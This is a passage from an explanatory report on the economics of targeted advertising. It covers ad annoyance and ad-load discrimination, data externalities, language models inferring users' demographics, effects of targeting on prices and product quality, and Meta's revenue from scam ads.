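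The valuations help separate the two explanations, because someone who is stuck on Facebook and hates the ads should still want less money to leave. The medians differ by only 90 cents, which suggests that the typical user doesn't mind the ads much. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, with ads making up an eighth of it, would see nearly two hours of ads a month if an ad took as long as any other post. If the cost is no more than $3.18, they would be valuing that time at less than $1.70 an hour. More likely, they scroll past most ads in a second or two.

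Ads may bother people more when they can't scroll past them. In a 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment by Huang and others on Pandora, a music service whose ads interrupt the songs. More ads led people to listen less and to switch to paid subscriptions. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found, so short studies may understate the effect of ads. By contrast, Sahni and Zhang found that users of a search engine were more satisfied when they saw more ads, perhaps because people searching for something to buy often want to see what is for sale.

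*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to valuing a platform by asking people one at a time, which is that this measure takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Suppose a student would want $40 to leave Instagram for a month while her friends stayed, but would pay $10 for the whole campus to leave at once. The usual survey would value Instagram at $40 a month to her, though she would be $10 better off if it didn't exist. In experiments with college students, with real money at stake, TikTok and Instagram benefited users by the usual measure but harmed them once the researchers counted the harm of being left out. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), calls this situation a product market trap.

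This objection weakens the $31 figure more than the 90-cent one. If people stay on Facebook partly because they would miss out by leaving, that pressure affects users with and without ads alike and largely cancels out when we compare the two groups. We can therefore still use the experiment to estimate roughly how much the ads annoy people. But the $31 doesn't prove that the service makes up for its ads. Bursztyn and colleagues studied students on two other apps, so we don't know how many Facebook users are trapped in the same way.

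Brynjolfsson and colleagues also removed ads for only a small share of users. If Facebook removed them for everyone, people might post more, lose a way of discovering products or face different prices in the shops. The experiment can't measure these effects.

### Who sees the most ads

A platform that knows its users can also vary how many ads each of them sees. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that about one in eight items in the average Facebook feed was an ad, but the standard deviation across users was 4.6 percentage points, about a third of the average. Lasting differences between people accounted for 67% of the variation in daily ad load. The researchers call this practice ad-load discrimination, by analogy with an airline that charges business travellers more because they will fly anyway.

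In their model, a platform profits most by showing more ads to people who are less likely to cut back their use, and fewer to people whose presence keeps others on the platform. The data fit both predictions. Users with more Facebook friends than the median saw fewer ads, and ad loads were nearly 2 percentage points lower for the half of users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads than for the other half. Age predicted ad load better than any other trait they examined, which is consistent with older users being less sensitive to ads and more valuable to advertisers.

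Some of this may reflect demand from advertisers. They compete harder for some people than for others, so more ads may qualify to appear in those people's feeds even if Facebook doesn't estimate who would tolerate them. Users who were worth more to advertisers did see more ads. When the extension hid the ads, Facebook also kept supplying as many as before, which suggests that it wasn't constantly testing how each person would react.

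The effect on users is much the same in either case. The people who stay see the most ads, and some of them may mind a great deal. For example, a housebound man who uses Facebook to keep up with his grandchildren might hate the ads but keep using it anyway.

Anderson and Peitz's prediction that smaller platforms show more ads fits these data less well. The average ad load was 12.8% on Facebook, 11.4% on X and 8.7% on Reddit. But the three platforms differ in many ways besides size, so this is weak evidence against the model.

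### Does better targeting lower the cost?

The replacement experiment is the best evidence that targeting makes ads less annoying. People spent less time on Facebook with untargeted ads than with targeted ones, at least after a few months, which suggests that untargeted ads put them off more. But time spent is an imperfect guide to wellbeing, and the swap didn't measurably change how much people valued Facebook. The experiment also compared Facebook's targeting with almost none, so the gain from slightly better targeting, such as Meta's new AI models provide, is probably much smaller.

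Platforms may respond to less annoying ads by showing more of them, for example if better targeting reduces the annoyance per ad from 0.7 to 0.4 in Anderson and Coate's model.

| | Ads before | Ads after | Total annoyance before | Total annoyance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, fixed audience | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Two channels that are close substitutes | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.086 | 0.076 |
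| Monopolist that starts charging each advertiser its full value | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In the first row, users get the full benefit because the monopolist was already ignoring their annoyance and has no reason to change the number of ads. In the second row, the channels had been limiting ads for fear of losing viewers. When ads become more tolerable, the channels increase the number of ads by more than half, so total annoyance falls by only 11% even though each ad is 43% less annoying. In the third row, the data used to improve targeting also let the monopolist set a separate price for each advertiser, and users are worse off.

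Facebook seems closest to the first row, since its users respond so little to ads. Better targeting has therefore probably made its ads less annoying, though they already caused the typical user little annoyance. The main risk is that better predictions also help a platform find the people who will put up with more ads. Someone whose ad load rises from 10% to 15% is worse off unless each ad becomes at least a third less annoying.

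## Does one person's data expose others?

Platforms target ads partly by comparing people. A platform that knows what thousands of runners buy can guess what a new runner will buy, even if she has told it almost nothing about herself. So when one person shares data, the platform learns something about everyone who resembles her. Economists call this a data externality. The people affected did not agree to it and may never find out.

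*Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) gives examples of how one person's data can expose others. MIT students showed that they could predict whether a man was gay from how many of his Facebook friends were. Geneticists have found that DNA tests from 2% of a population are enough to identify nearly everyone else. Refusing to share data can be revealing too. When careful drivers let an insurer track their driving in return for a discount, the insurer can infer that the rest are probably less careful, and charge them more.

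### Two sisters and a platform

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a market in which a platform buys users' data. Each user has a type, a number that the platform would like to know, such as how much keener she is on running than the average person. Types are normally distributed and correlated across users, so if one sister is keen on running, the other probably is too. A user's data equal her type plus random noise, because clicks and searches reveal her type only imprecisely.

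The platform uses all the data it has bought to estimate everyone's type. Leaked information about a user is how much these data reduce the platform's average squared error in estimating her type. If types have a variance of 1, the error is 1 when the platform has no data, so leaked information runs from 0 (it has learned nothing) to 1 (it knows her type exactly).

Each unit of leaked information earns the platform 1 and makes the user worse off by *v*, her value of privacy. She may value privacy because she fears higher prices or wants to keep her life to herself. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, adds that people who suspect someone is monitoring them may hesitate to look up medical information or read about certain political topics. The platform gains more from the information than the user loses if *v* is below 1, and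 less if *v* is above 1.

The platform makes each user one offer for her data, which she can accept or refuse. Few platforms pay cash, but in the model the payment can also be a service, such as free email.

Suppose Ana and Bea are the only users. Their types each have variance 1 and have correlation *r* with each other, and the noise also has variance 1. If only Ana sells her data, that data leaks 1/2 about Ana and *r*²/2 about Bea. If both sell, their data leaks 2/(4 − *r*²) about each.

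Ana doesn't much mind what the platform knows, so her *v*, the value she places on privacy, is 0.5. Her sister Bea is more private and has a *v* of 3. If the correlation is 0.9, Ana's data leak 0.5 about herself and 0.405 about Bea. Ana sells her data for 0.25, which just covers her own loss of privacy (0.5 × 0.5). The platform earns 0.905 from what it learns about both sisters and keeps 0.655 after paying Ana. Bea would want at least 0.67 for her data, more than the data would add to the platform's profit, so she doesn't sell. She still loses about 1.2 (3 × 0.405) because of Ana's sale.

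| Correlation | Ana | Bea | Platform | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.375 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1.215 | +0.655 | −0.56 |

If the sisters had nothing in common, Ana's sale of her data would be a good thing. At a correlation of 0.5 between them, Bea's loss exactly cancels the platform's profit. At 0.9, Ana, Bea and the platform would be better off in total if nobody could sell data.

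In principle they could solve this by bargaining, as Coase suggested. Bea would pay up to 1.2 to keep Ana's data off the market, and the platform would lose only 0.655. But a real user resembles thousands of people she has never met, and paying one of them to withhold their data would achieve very little.

The result also depends on how much Bea values privacy. At a correlation of 0.9, total surplus is negative only if her *v* is above 1.5, and we can't determine from the model how many people value privacy that much.

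Weak resemblances between people can also do harm if there are enough of them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group. In one group everyone has a *v* of 0.9 and sells. If everyone in the other has a *v* of 5, a correlation of about 0.06 across the groups is enough to make total surplus negative. Each seller reveals very little about any outsider, but the platform combines the data of ten sellers and learns about ten outsiders. Total surplus also turns negative more easily because the sellers' *v* is so close to 1 that their own sales create hardly any value.

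### Why people sell so cheaply

Ana's sale also lowers the price of Bea's data. If Ana hadn't sold, Bea would want 1.50 for her own data (3 × 0.5). Once Ana has sold, Bea's data would leak only another 0.222 about her, so she would accept 0.67 (3 × 0.222), even though she values her privacy as much as before.

This can draw in people who would otherwise refuse. Suppose Bea's *v* is 2. If she and Ana had nothing in common, she would want 1.00 for data worth only 0.50 to the platform, so she wouldn't sell. Because they are sisters, she sells for 0.44. Bea's data also expose Ana, whose price falls from 0.25 to 0.11. Both accept willingly, but Ana ends up 0.20 worse off and Bea 0.81 worse off than if neither had sold. At these prices, though, each sister would refuse if she expected the other to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when either outcome is possible, users settle on the one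 that is better for the platform.

Choi and colleagues find a similar problem in a model where a platform's data also expose people who don't use it. Suppose 60 people use a service and 40 do not, and collecting a certain kind of data costs each user $5 in lost privacy and each non-user $4. The total harm is $460. But a user who left would still lose $4, so leaving would save her only $1, and the platform can keep all its users by cutting each user's price by $1, or $60 in total. It will collect the data if doing so brings in more than $60, even though society gains only if it brings in more than $460.

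The users in this model understand exactly what they are agreeing to, so clearer explanations would not help. They also all feel the same about privacy, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model the problem arises mainly because people differ, and those who don't mind sharing their data expose those who do.

People often say they value privacy and then give up their data for very little, which some economists take as a sign that they don't really care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that accepting a low price is rational once other people have disclosed so much. Either explanation could be right, since both predict low prices. A better test would be to ask people what they would pay for a platform to delete everyone's data at once, much as Bursztyn and colleagues asked students about their whole campus leaving Instagram.

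### Rival platforms and mediators

In Acemoglu and colleagues' version with two platforms, users' data expose only others on the same platform, so Bea can protect herself from exposure through Ana's data by moving to a platform that Ana doesn't use. But she loses touch with Ana, and a social network is worth more when everyone is on the same one. A rival platform can split the network by attracting users who have fewer people like them there to expose them. Competition can therefore lead to a worse outcome than a monopoly, even when the only people who resemble each other are those with a *v* below 1.

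Competition helps in some cases. If users would lose a great deal by splitting across platforms, they may all join one, and the threat that they will leave together can stop it from buying data that do more harm than good.

Outside the model, moving may not protect Bea at all, because companies trade data. Choi and colleagues show that small websites can profit from collecting data they would not have collected for their own use, because data brokers buy data from many sites and combine them.

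Acemoglu and colleagues propose a technical remedy called decorrelation, which removes information about people who have chosen not to share their data. A trusted mediator first collects both sisters' data. If only Ana wants to sell, the mediator passes on Ana's figure minus *r* times Bea's, where *r* is the correlation between the two. If *r* is 0.9, Ana's figure is 2 and Bea's is 1, the platform receives 1.1. A high number means that Ana is keener on running than Bea's interest would predict, but the platform can't tell from it whether Bea is keen.

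Contrary to what the paper states, the platform can't learn as much about Ana as before when the sisters are so alike, because any information that identifies Ana's type also reveals Bea's. At a correlation of 0.9, leaked information about Ana falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, which protects Bea but leaves Ana with almost nothing to sell. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.28, and total surplus rises from zero to 0.14. Decorrelation therefore looks most useful when people resemble each other only moderately.

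The mediator also needs Bea's data to protect her, and she may not want to hand them over. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on trust. They suggest a more practical version that removes only the correlations between broad classes of user. They also mention letting users decide whether a platform may choose their ads using other people's data.

### When other people's data help

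Many economists worry about the opposite problem, that people share too little data. One person's data can improve products and research for others, and the person who shares it isn't paid for those benefits. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) point out in *The Economics of Social Data* that Google's search results draw on previous users' choices, and that Waze combines data from many drivers to give each one directions.

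In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, the platform gets all the benefit of the data, so it has a strong incentive to collect them. This assumption fits advertising better than research on rare diseases, where most of the benefit goes to future patients.

Bergemann and colleagues allow for both problems. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers who are unsure how much they would like a product. It can share what it learns with them, and can also sell it to the company that sets the price. Suppose a hundred people see the same flattering photo of a hotel. Their tastes differ, but the photo raises everyone's expectations by the same amount. By pooling their data, the intermediary can estimate this error, and each person can correct for it. Sharing makes these consumers better off, but the intermediary may not be able to profit from it, because the others' data can't replace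 any one person's, so it has to pay each of them more.

When people have very similar tastes and already know what they want, they learn almost nothing from their pooled data, but the seller can better estimate how much they will pay. Sharing data in this case does harm overall, yet it is profitable because the intermediary can learn about each person from the others and so needs to pay each of them very little. A market can therefore produce too much of this kind of sharing and too little of another.

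The intermediary has one incentive that benefits society. If consumers look alike before it collects any data, it withholds their identities from the seller whenever revealing them would reduce total surplus. The seller then learns about the market as a whole but can't set a separate price for each person.

The same kind of disclosure can also help some people and harm others. In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, Sun (2026) studies a firm that passes information about its customer to a second seller. Suppose an insurer thinks that 30% of a group would pay $300 for a policy and the rest only $100. If supplying the policy costs nothing, as in Sun's model, the insurer earns most by charging everyone $100. If data about a similar customer raise its estimate to 40%, it earns more by charging $300, and the people who would pay only $100 go without. Data that lowered the estimate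 back to 30% would help them.

### What better inference changes

These models are not specifically about AI, but they suggest two ways it could matter. A better system may learn more from each person's own record, which in the model means less noise. It may also find connections between people that older systems missed. The true correlation between Ana and Bea stays the same, but a platform can exploit only as much of it as it can detect, so a better system in effect raises *r*. Acemoglu and colleagues did not test this interpretation of the model.

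| | Usable correlation | Noise variance | Bea's loss | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Reads each record better | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Finds more connections | 0.9 | 1 | 1.215 | −0.56 |
| Does both | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.94 | −0.90 |

Here Ana's *v* is again 0.5 and Bea's is 3. If the platform reads each record better, Bea's loss and the platform's profit both rise by 60%, so total surplus stays at zero. If it finds more connections, Bea's loss more than triples and total surplus becomes negative. The externality grows in both cases because nobody compensates Bea.

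Recent studies show how much language models can infer about people that the data don't state. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket. The table gives the model's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

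| | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional machine learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, so the result for country may be less impressive than it looks. When the language model settled on the right gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages.

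These people had all shared their own messages with ChatGPT, so the study doesn't measure leaks about someone who shares nothing. But the language model did not need to be trained on this group. It had already learned from the writing of millions of strangers how men and women tend to write, and it could use that to infer what these users had not told it. Those strangers correspond to Ana in the example of the sisters.

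The language model also relied heavily on stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a wrong guess does not harm the user, but in practice a woman may miss useful ads if a platform takes her for a man.

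Personality may be harder to infer than gender. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared language models' judgements of 555 interviews with personality questionnaires the interviewees had filled in, and concluded that the models' ability was limited. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, such as GPT-4.1 Mini.

The ads a person sees can reveal what a platform has inferred about her. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. It identified people's gender 75% of the time and their preferred political party 40% of the time, compared with about 50% and 20% for random guesses based on national statistics. It did no better than such guesses at naming a person's exact income bracket, although its errors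 were smaller. A browser extension that finds coupons or blocks ads already has permission to read the page, so it could collect the same ads. Private information about a person could then reach companies she has never dealt with.

People also tell chatbots about others directly. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. The researchers tested eight open language models on 97 invented scenarios of this kind. Six models recognised that the information belonged to several people more than 90% of the time, but seven scored below 74% at identifying who else it would expose. The first result may overstate the models' ability, because the right answer to the question about shared ownership was always yes. A chatbot company that sells ads could use such messages to profile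 the people they mention as well as the person who typed them.

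## Do targeted ads raise prices or steer people to worse products?

Platforms charge advertisers a lot for access to people whose tastes they can predict. In economic models, the link between these charges and higher prices is less direct than advertisers passing the charges on to shoppers, and some of the people who pay more never use the platform.

### Advertising to keep up with rivals

Two firms compete for a total profit of 100, and each gets 50 if neither advertises. An ad campaign costs 20. A firm that advertises alone takes 80 of the 100 and keeps 60 after paying for the campaign. If both advertise, the campaigns cancel out and each firm keeps 30.

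| What a firm keeps | Rival doesn't advertise | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't advertise | 50 | 20 |
| Firm advertises | 60 | 30 |

Moradi and colleagues think that merchants who buy targeted ads may be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, though they note that few studies have tested this. In such a dilemma, two rival firms might each earn 10 more by advertising, whatever the other does, but both end up 20 worse off than if neither had advertised. They compare this to the restaurant trade in New York, where an analysis suggested that competition could push restaurants to join the booking platform OpenTable even if they gained nothing from it. The restaurants then passed the cost on to diners.

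Most of the 40 that the two firms spend is a transfer to the platform, which may use it to fund a free search engine or video site, or keep it as profit. The waste is the labour, equipment and electricity that went into ads that cancelled each other out. If those were worth 6, 6 is waste and 34 is a transfer. AI could increase the waste, because ad models also use up computing power.

Better targeting also lets the platform charge more. In the example, each firm would pay up to 30 for a campaign, because going without one costs it 30 in profit. If sharper predictions let a lone advertiser take 90 instead of 80, each firm would pay up to 40. A platform that charged the maximum would then collect 80 instead of 60, leaving each firm with 10 instead of 20. The firms can gain only if targeting also raises their combined profit before ad fees above 100, by finding people who would otherwise have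 bought from neither.

Some merchants may pay more for ads than the ads are worth to them. Moradi and colleagues describe a field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang in which an ad platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from the ads but charged the merchant about 8.12% of it. The ads worked best on people who were already likely to buy.

None of this proves that shoppers pay more. A fixed fee of 20 doesn't change which price earns a firm the most, so at first the fee comes out of its profit. Prices are more likely to rise if the firm pays for each sale, which acts like a higher production cost, or if the fees drive some rivals out of business. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2023) cites both sides. Britain's competition regulator expects firms to pass on higher ad costs even in very competitive markets, while Hal Varian modelled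 an online merchant whose prices need not rise when ads become more expensive.

### How people off the platform end up paying

Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu find another way ads can raise prices, even if firms don't pass on the cost of advertising. In their model, people who don't use the platform know only one firm and buy from its shop. People who use it see an ad for the product they like best, at a price chosen for them. Someone who would pay only $40 is charged $40. The firm can't charge $90 to someone willing to pay it if the shop price is lower, because she can look up that price and pay it instead. Raising the shop price therefore lets the firm charge its keenest customers on the platform more.

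The table shows this for two firms whose products cost nothing to make. Each person values each product at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. The gains are consumer surplus, averaged across the group, including people who don't buy.

| | Shop price | Average gain, non-users | Average gain, platform users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | $50 | $12.50 | – |
| Half of people on the platform, auctions | $59 | $8.60 | $14.80 |
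| Half on the platform, managed campaigns | $73 | $3.60 | $6.50 |
| Four-fifths on the platform, auctions | $69 | $4.80 | $8.60 |
| Four-fifths on the platform, managed campaigns | $90 | $0.50 | $1.10 |

When the platform uses auctions and half of people are on it, users are better off than without it, because finding the product they prefer outweighs the higher price. Non-users lose about $4 each. Those who value the product at between $50 and $59 stop buying it, which is a welfare loss, and those who value it more highly still buy it but pay the firm $9 more. Total surplus rises because many users find a better product, but the firms and the platform together gain more than the entire increase.

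Each person who joins the platform pushes up prices for everyone else. But in older models of shopping, people who compare offers lower prices even for those who don't, because they force shops to compete.

In a managed campaign, a firm pays the platform a fixed fee and lets the platform choose its ads and the price offered to each customer. If a rival cuts its shop price, the platform immediately improves the firm's offer so that no customer leaves. Firms therefore have little reason to cut their shop prices, and the shop price rises to $73. It would stay at $73 even if the platform halved its fee.

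Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu liken managed campaigns to Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max. As advertisers hand more decisions to such AI tools, markets could move from the auction rows of the table towards the managed ones. The real effect is probably much smaller than in the model, because the model assumes that one platform knows exactly what everyone would pay and that people off the platform never compare shops.

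### A worse machine in the shop

Personal prices are also rare in practice. Platforms more often show different products to different people. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models this practice and finds that it gives sellers a reason to lower the quality of the products they sell off the platform.

Suppose a firm sells coffee machines. Half its customers are enthusiasts who would pay $40 for each unit of quality, and the rest are casual drinkers who would pay $30. A machine costs $5 times the square of its quality to make. If the firm had only a shop, it would earn most by selling a basic machine of quality 2 for $60 and a premium one of quality 4 for $140. An enthusiast values the premium machine at $160, but she values the basic one at $80 and would gain $20 by buying it for $60. The firm has to offer her the same $20 gain on the premium machine,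 or she won't buy it.

The platform can tell the two groups apart. It shows enthusiasts the premium machine and casual drinkers a machine of quality 3 for $90. But enthusiasts can still buy the shop's basic machine, so the firm makes that machine less tempting.

| Customers on the platform | Basic machine in the shop | Price of premium machine everywhere | Enthusiast's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quality 2, $60 | $140 | $20 |
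| Half | Quality 1, $30 | $150 | $10 |
| Two-thirds | Not sold | $160 | 0 |

Casual drinkers on the platform get a better machine than before, but they pay as much as it is worth to them. Casual drinkers off the platform get a worse machine and eventually none.

In Bergemann and Bonatti's full model, there are several sellers, and the platform knows better than shoppers do which seller suits them. Shoppers trust its recommendation and consider only the advertised seller, which frees that seller from competition. More accurate data improves these matches and would help shoppers if prices stayed the same, but prices change, and the platform takes most of the extra value because a seller that refuses to pay loses every customer on the platform. As the platform grows, a person with given tastes gains less from buying, whether or not she uses the platform.

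### Personal discounts and higher list prices

Targeted ads often carry discounts, which seem to benefit shoppers. In *Price Discrimination in the Information Age*, Anderson, Baik and Larson (2022) model firms that set a public list price and can then pay to send a personal discount to anyone they choose.

Suppose two firms each sell an annual subscription that costs nothing to supply, and every household buys one of the two. Each household values each subscription at somewhere between $200 and $300. Without targeting, both firms charge $50, because a firm that charged more would lose too many households that only slightly prefer its subscription.

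Now suppose each firm can send personal discounts, which cost $20 each to send. The rival tries to win households with a mild preference by sending them a discount, and their favourite firm may send one to keep them. Since each firm can now use discounts to compete for these households, it sets its list price mainly for its most devoted customers, and raises it to $80. A household that prefers one firm by $70 is captive, because it would rather pay its favourite $80 than pay the rival $20, which would barely cover the cost of sending the discount.

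| Cost of sending a discount | List price | Captive households | Average effect on households |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting | $50 | – | – |
| $20 | $80 | 16% | $13 worse off |
| $5 | $95 | 1% | $4 better off |

Firms' profits fall by about a third in both cases, because they spend so much on fighting over households.

AI could lower the cost of working out who would respond to which discount and of making the ad. As that cost falls, targeting could first harm consumers and then benefit most of them. In this example, nobody would send discounts if each one cost more than $50 to send. Cutting the cost to $20 makes targeting worthwhile and hurts households. A further cut to $5 helps most of them, although the captive households still pay the highest price.

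Targeting raises list prices here because of how the strength of preference for one firm varies across households. Many households have a mild preference, and the number with stronger preferences falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Anderson and colleagues think most markets look like this. If the number instead fell slowly at first and then quickly, targeting would lower list prices.

In the markets they consider typical, a person who opts out of targeting also helps other people. Firms can't reach her with a discount, so they compete for her by lowering the list price, which is the starting point for everyone else's discounts. Opting out is less beneficial in earlier models. In one by Belleflamme and Vergote, a monopolist raises its regular price to discourage customers from hiding, which leaves consumers worse off than if hiding were impossible.

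### When targeting lowers prices

The effect on shoppers depends largely on what the seller learns about them. Varian points out that a shopper benefits if a seller knows what she likes, but may lose if it knows the most she would pay. Bergemann and Bonatti find that consumers gain when the platform tells sellers only how groups of people rank the sellers, and keeps each person's willingness to pay private. In Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu's version, a similar restriction makes shop prices lower than under managed campaigns, but people with a low willingness to pay lose their personal discounts.

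In Bergemann and Bonatti's model, all prices also fall, on and off the platform, if the platform adds ordinary search links that show every seller's products and prices, because sellers then have to compete again. The platform earns less, so it has no reason to add such links itself, though an AI shopping assistant might do the comparing instead. Telling shoppers more about their own tastes reduces what the platform can charge sellers but leaves product prices unchanged.

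Bird and Neeman (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy on Market Structure and Prices*, compare a market where firms can target ads with one where privacy protection leaves consumers to search for themselves. They find that protecting privacy makes consumers worse off if firms charge different prices to people who search and people who see ads, but better off if firms charge both groups the same price. In Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu's model, by contrast, the freedom to charge different prices pushes up the shop price. Economists therefore can't say in general whether charging different prices makes targeting better or worse for consumers.

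These models all assume that people judge ads correctly. Prices can also rise because naive users overvalue what they see. But in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) find that targeted persuasion can leave consumers much better or much worse off than uniform persuasion.

Some evidence suggests that algorithms can lower prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes a study by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao of nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, where sellers' prices partly reflect what they bid for prominent placement. Prices were lower in categories where many sellers used pricing algorithms and shoppers considered few options. Perhaps the algorithms learned to avoid the prisoner's dilemma of outbidding each other.

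### What shoppers find in ads and in search results

*Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on prices and quality. Its two experiments compared the products in people's ads with similar products from a Google search.

In the first experiment, as described in Schnadower Mustri and colleagues' 2022 draft, Americans who used Chrome visited websites chosen at random from a list of 129 that tend to show targeted ads. From each of three sites, they copied the link in an ad for a physical product. Research assistants then searched Google for competing products, starting from the description in the ad and broadening the search if they found none. About a week later, each participant rated up to nine products: three from their own ads, three competitors from the search results and three random products from other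 participants' ads.

The researchers have reported slightly different numbers over the years. The table uses those in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, Jiang's slides commenting on the work for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

| | First experiment | Second experiment, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 477 | 493 |
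| Products | 2,056 | 2,370 |
| Average price in ads, compared with similar products in search results | 8.5% higher | 25% higher |

Similar products can differ in quality, so part of this price gap might exist because the advertised products are better. But according to the abstract of the paper's 2023 version, prices were also higher in the ads when different sellers offered exactly the same product, which is stronger evidence that people who buy through ads overpay.

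The sellers in the ads also had worse grades on average from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates companies from A+ to F. In the second experiment, sellers with an F were significantly more common in ads than in search results.

Participants were more willing to buy the products in their own ads than random products, mainly because they found those products more relevant. Even so, they rated the relevance of their own ads as low. In the second experiment, the advantage over random products came from items that participants had already searched for, and ads for such items don't save much searching.

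The researchers used these answers to estimate consumer surplus, which was highest for search results, lower for targeted ads and lowest for random products. In the 2023 version, search was only slightly ahead of ads after accounting for seller quality. These estimates rely on what people said they would buy, which is weaker evidence than the prices.

After finding the higher prices, the researchers explained them with a 1980 model by Varian, in which shops charge different prices because some customers compare prices and others don't. Ad auctions may also favour more expensive sellers. Suppose two shops each pay $30 for the same lamp. One sells it for $40, and 3% of the people who see its ad buy it. The other sells it for $50, and 2% buy it. The cheaper shop earns $10 a sale, so each showing of its ad is worth 30 cents. The more expensive shop earns $20 a sale, so each showing is worth 40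 cents, and it wins the auction. An AI model that gets better at finding people who won't compare prices would strengthen the more expensive shop's position.

### Is search the right comparison?

Search results are a demanding comparison because the research assistants were paid to look for alternatives, whereas a shopper has to use her own time. Moradi and colleagues note that the price difference may offset this effort. Suppose a product costs $50 in search results and a shopper values her time at $20 an hour. If the advertised product costs 8.5% more, she pays an extra $4.25, which is worth it if the ad saves her at least 13 minutes. If it costs 25% more, the ad has to save her about 38 minutes. Few people spend that long looking for a $50 product, especially one they have already searched for.

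Without the ad, though, many people would not have searched. Someone who has never heard of a left-handed tin opener won't search for one. She would otherwise go without, so she may be glad of the ad even if she pays 25% more than the lowest price. But someone who buys a bad product on impulse would have been better off not buying anything.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of advertising. Because the random products came from other participants' targeted ads, their prices and sellers were on average the same as in the targeted condition. To learn whether targeting itself makes ads worse, researchers would need to compare targeted ads with ads that used no personal data. The experiments covered only display ads seen in Chrome on desktop computers, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not hold for phones, social media or Amazon.

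*Advertising and the Cost of Search*, a field experiment that began in May 2025 and is due to run until May 2027, avoids some of these problems. It changes the ads that people see during their own browsing, on computers and phones, for three months. One group sees ordinary personalised ads. The researchers don't tell participants to shop or search, so they can observe what people do with and without the usual ads instead of assuming that everyone would search well.

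### New products and small firms

The strongest case for targeted ads is that they help people find products and sellers they would otherwise miss. In Schnadower Mustri and colleagues' experiments, large sellers dominated the search results, while ads more often came from small, less familiar sellers. A new firm with a good product may have no other affordable way to reach the few people who want it. If it then takes customers from an established firm, prices may fall even for people who never saw its ads.

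Studies of ad blocking support part of this. Todri, in a study described in the 2022 draft, found that people spent less after installing an ad blocker, with the largest drop for brands that were new to them. This shows that ads bring unfamiliar brands to people's attention, though not that people were better off for buying them. Moradi and colleagues report that outright bans on advertising have tended to raise prices, which suggests that ads in general help firms compete.

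Apple provided another test in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Moradi and colleagues discuss a study by Aridor and others of the effect on online shops. Click rates fell by 37% for advertisers that relied more heavily on Facebook, and the revenue of those most dependent on Meta was 39.4% lower than it would have been without the change. Other firms moved their advertising to different platforms and didn't lose revenue.

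Whether shoppers also lost depends on which firms shrank, which click and revenue figures don't show. If the firms were good small businesses that couldn't find their customers any other way, shoppers missed products they would have liked. But the losses may have corrected a problem that targeting had created if the firms were selling poor products at high prices to people who didn't shop around.

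## How do ads contribute to fraud, discrimination and harmful content?

Unlike shoppers who overpay for an advertised product, people who buy from scam ads get nothing for their money. Ad systems can also discriminate by not showing job ads to people who would have applied, and ad revenue funds content that harms its readers or other people.

### Scam ads as a source of revenue

In late 2024 Meta projected internally that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Reuters reported this in November 2025, in an article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the same internal documents, Meta's users saw ads with clear signs of fraud 15 billion times a day. Those ads earned the company about $7 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per view.

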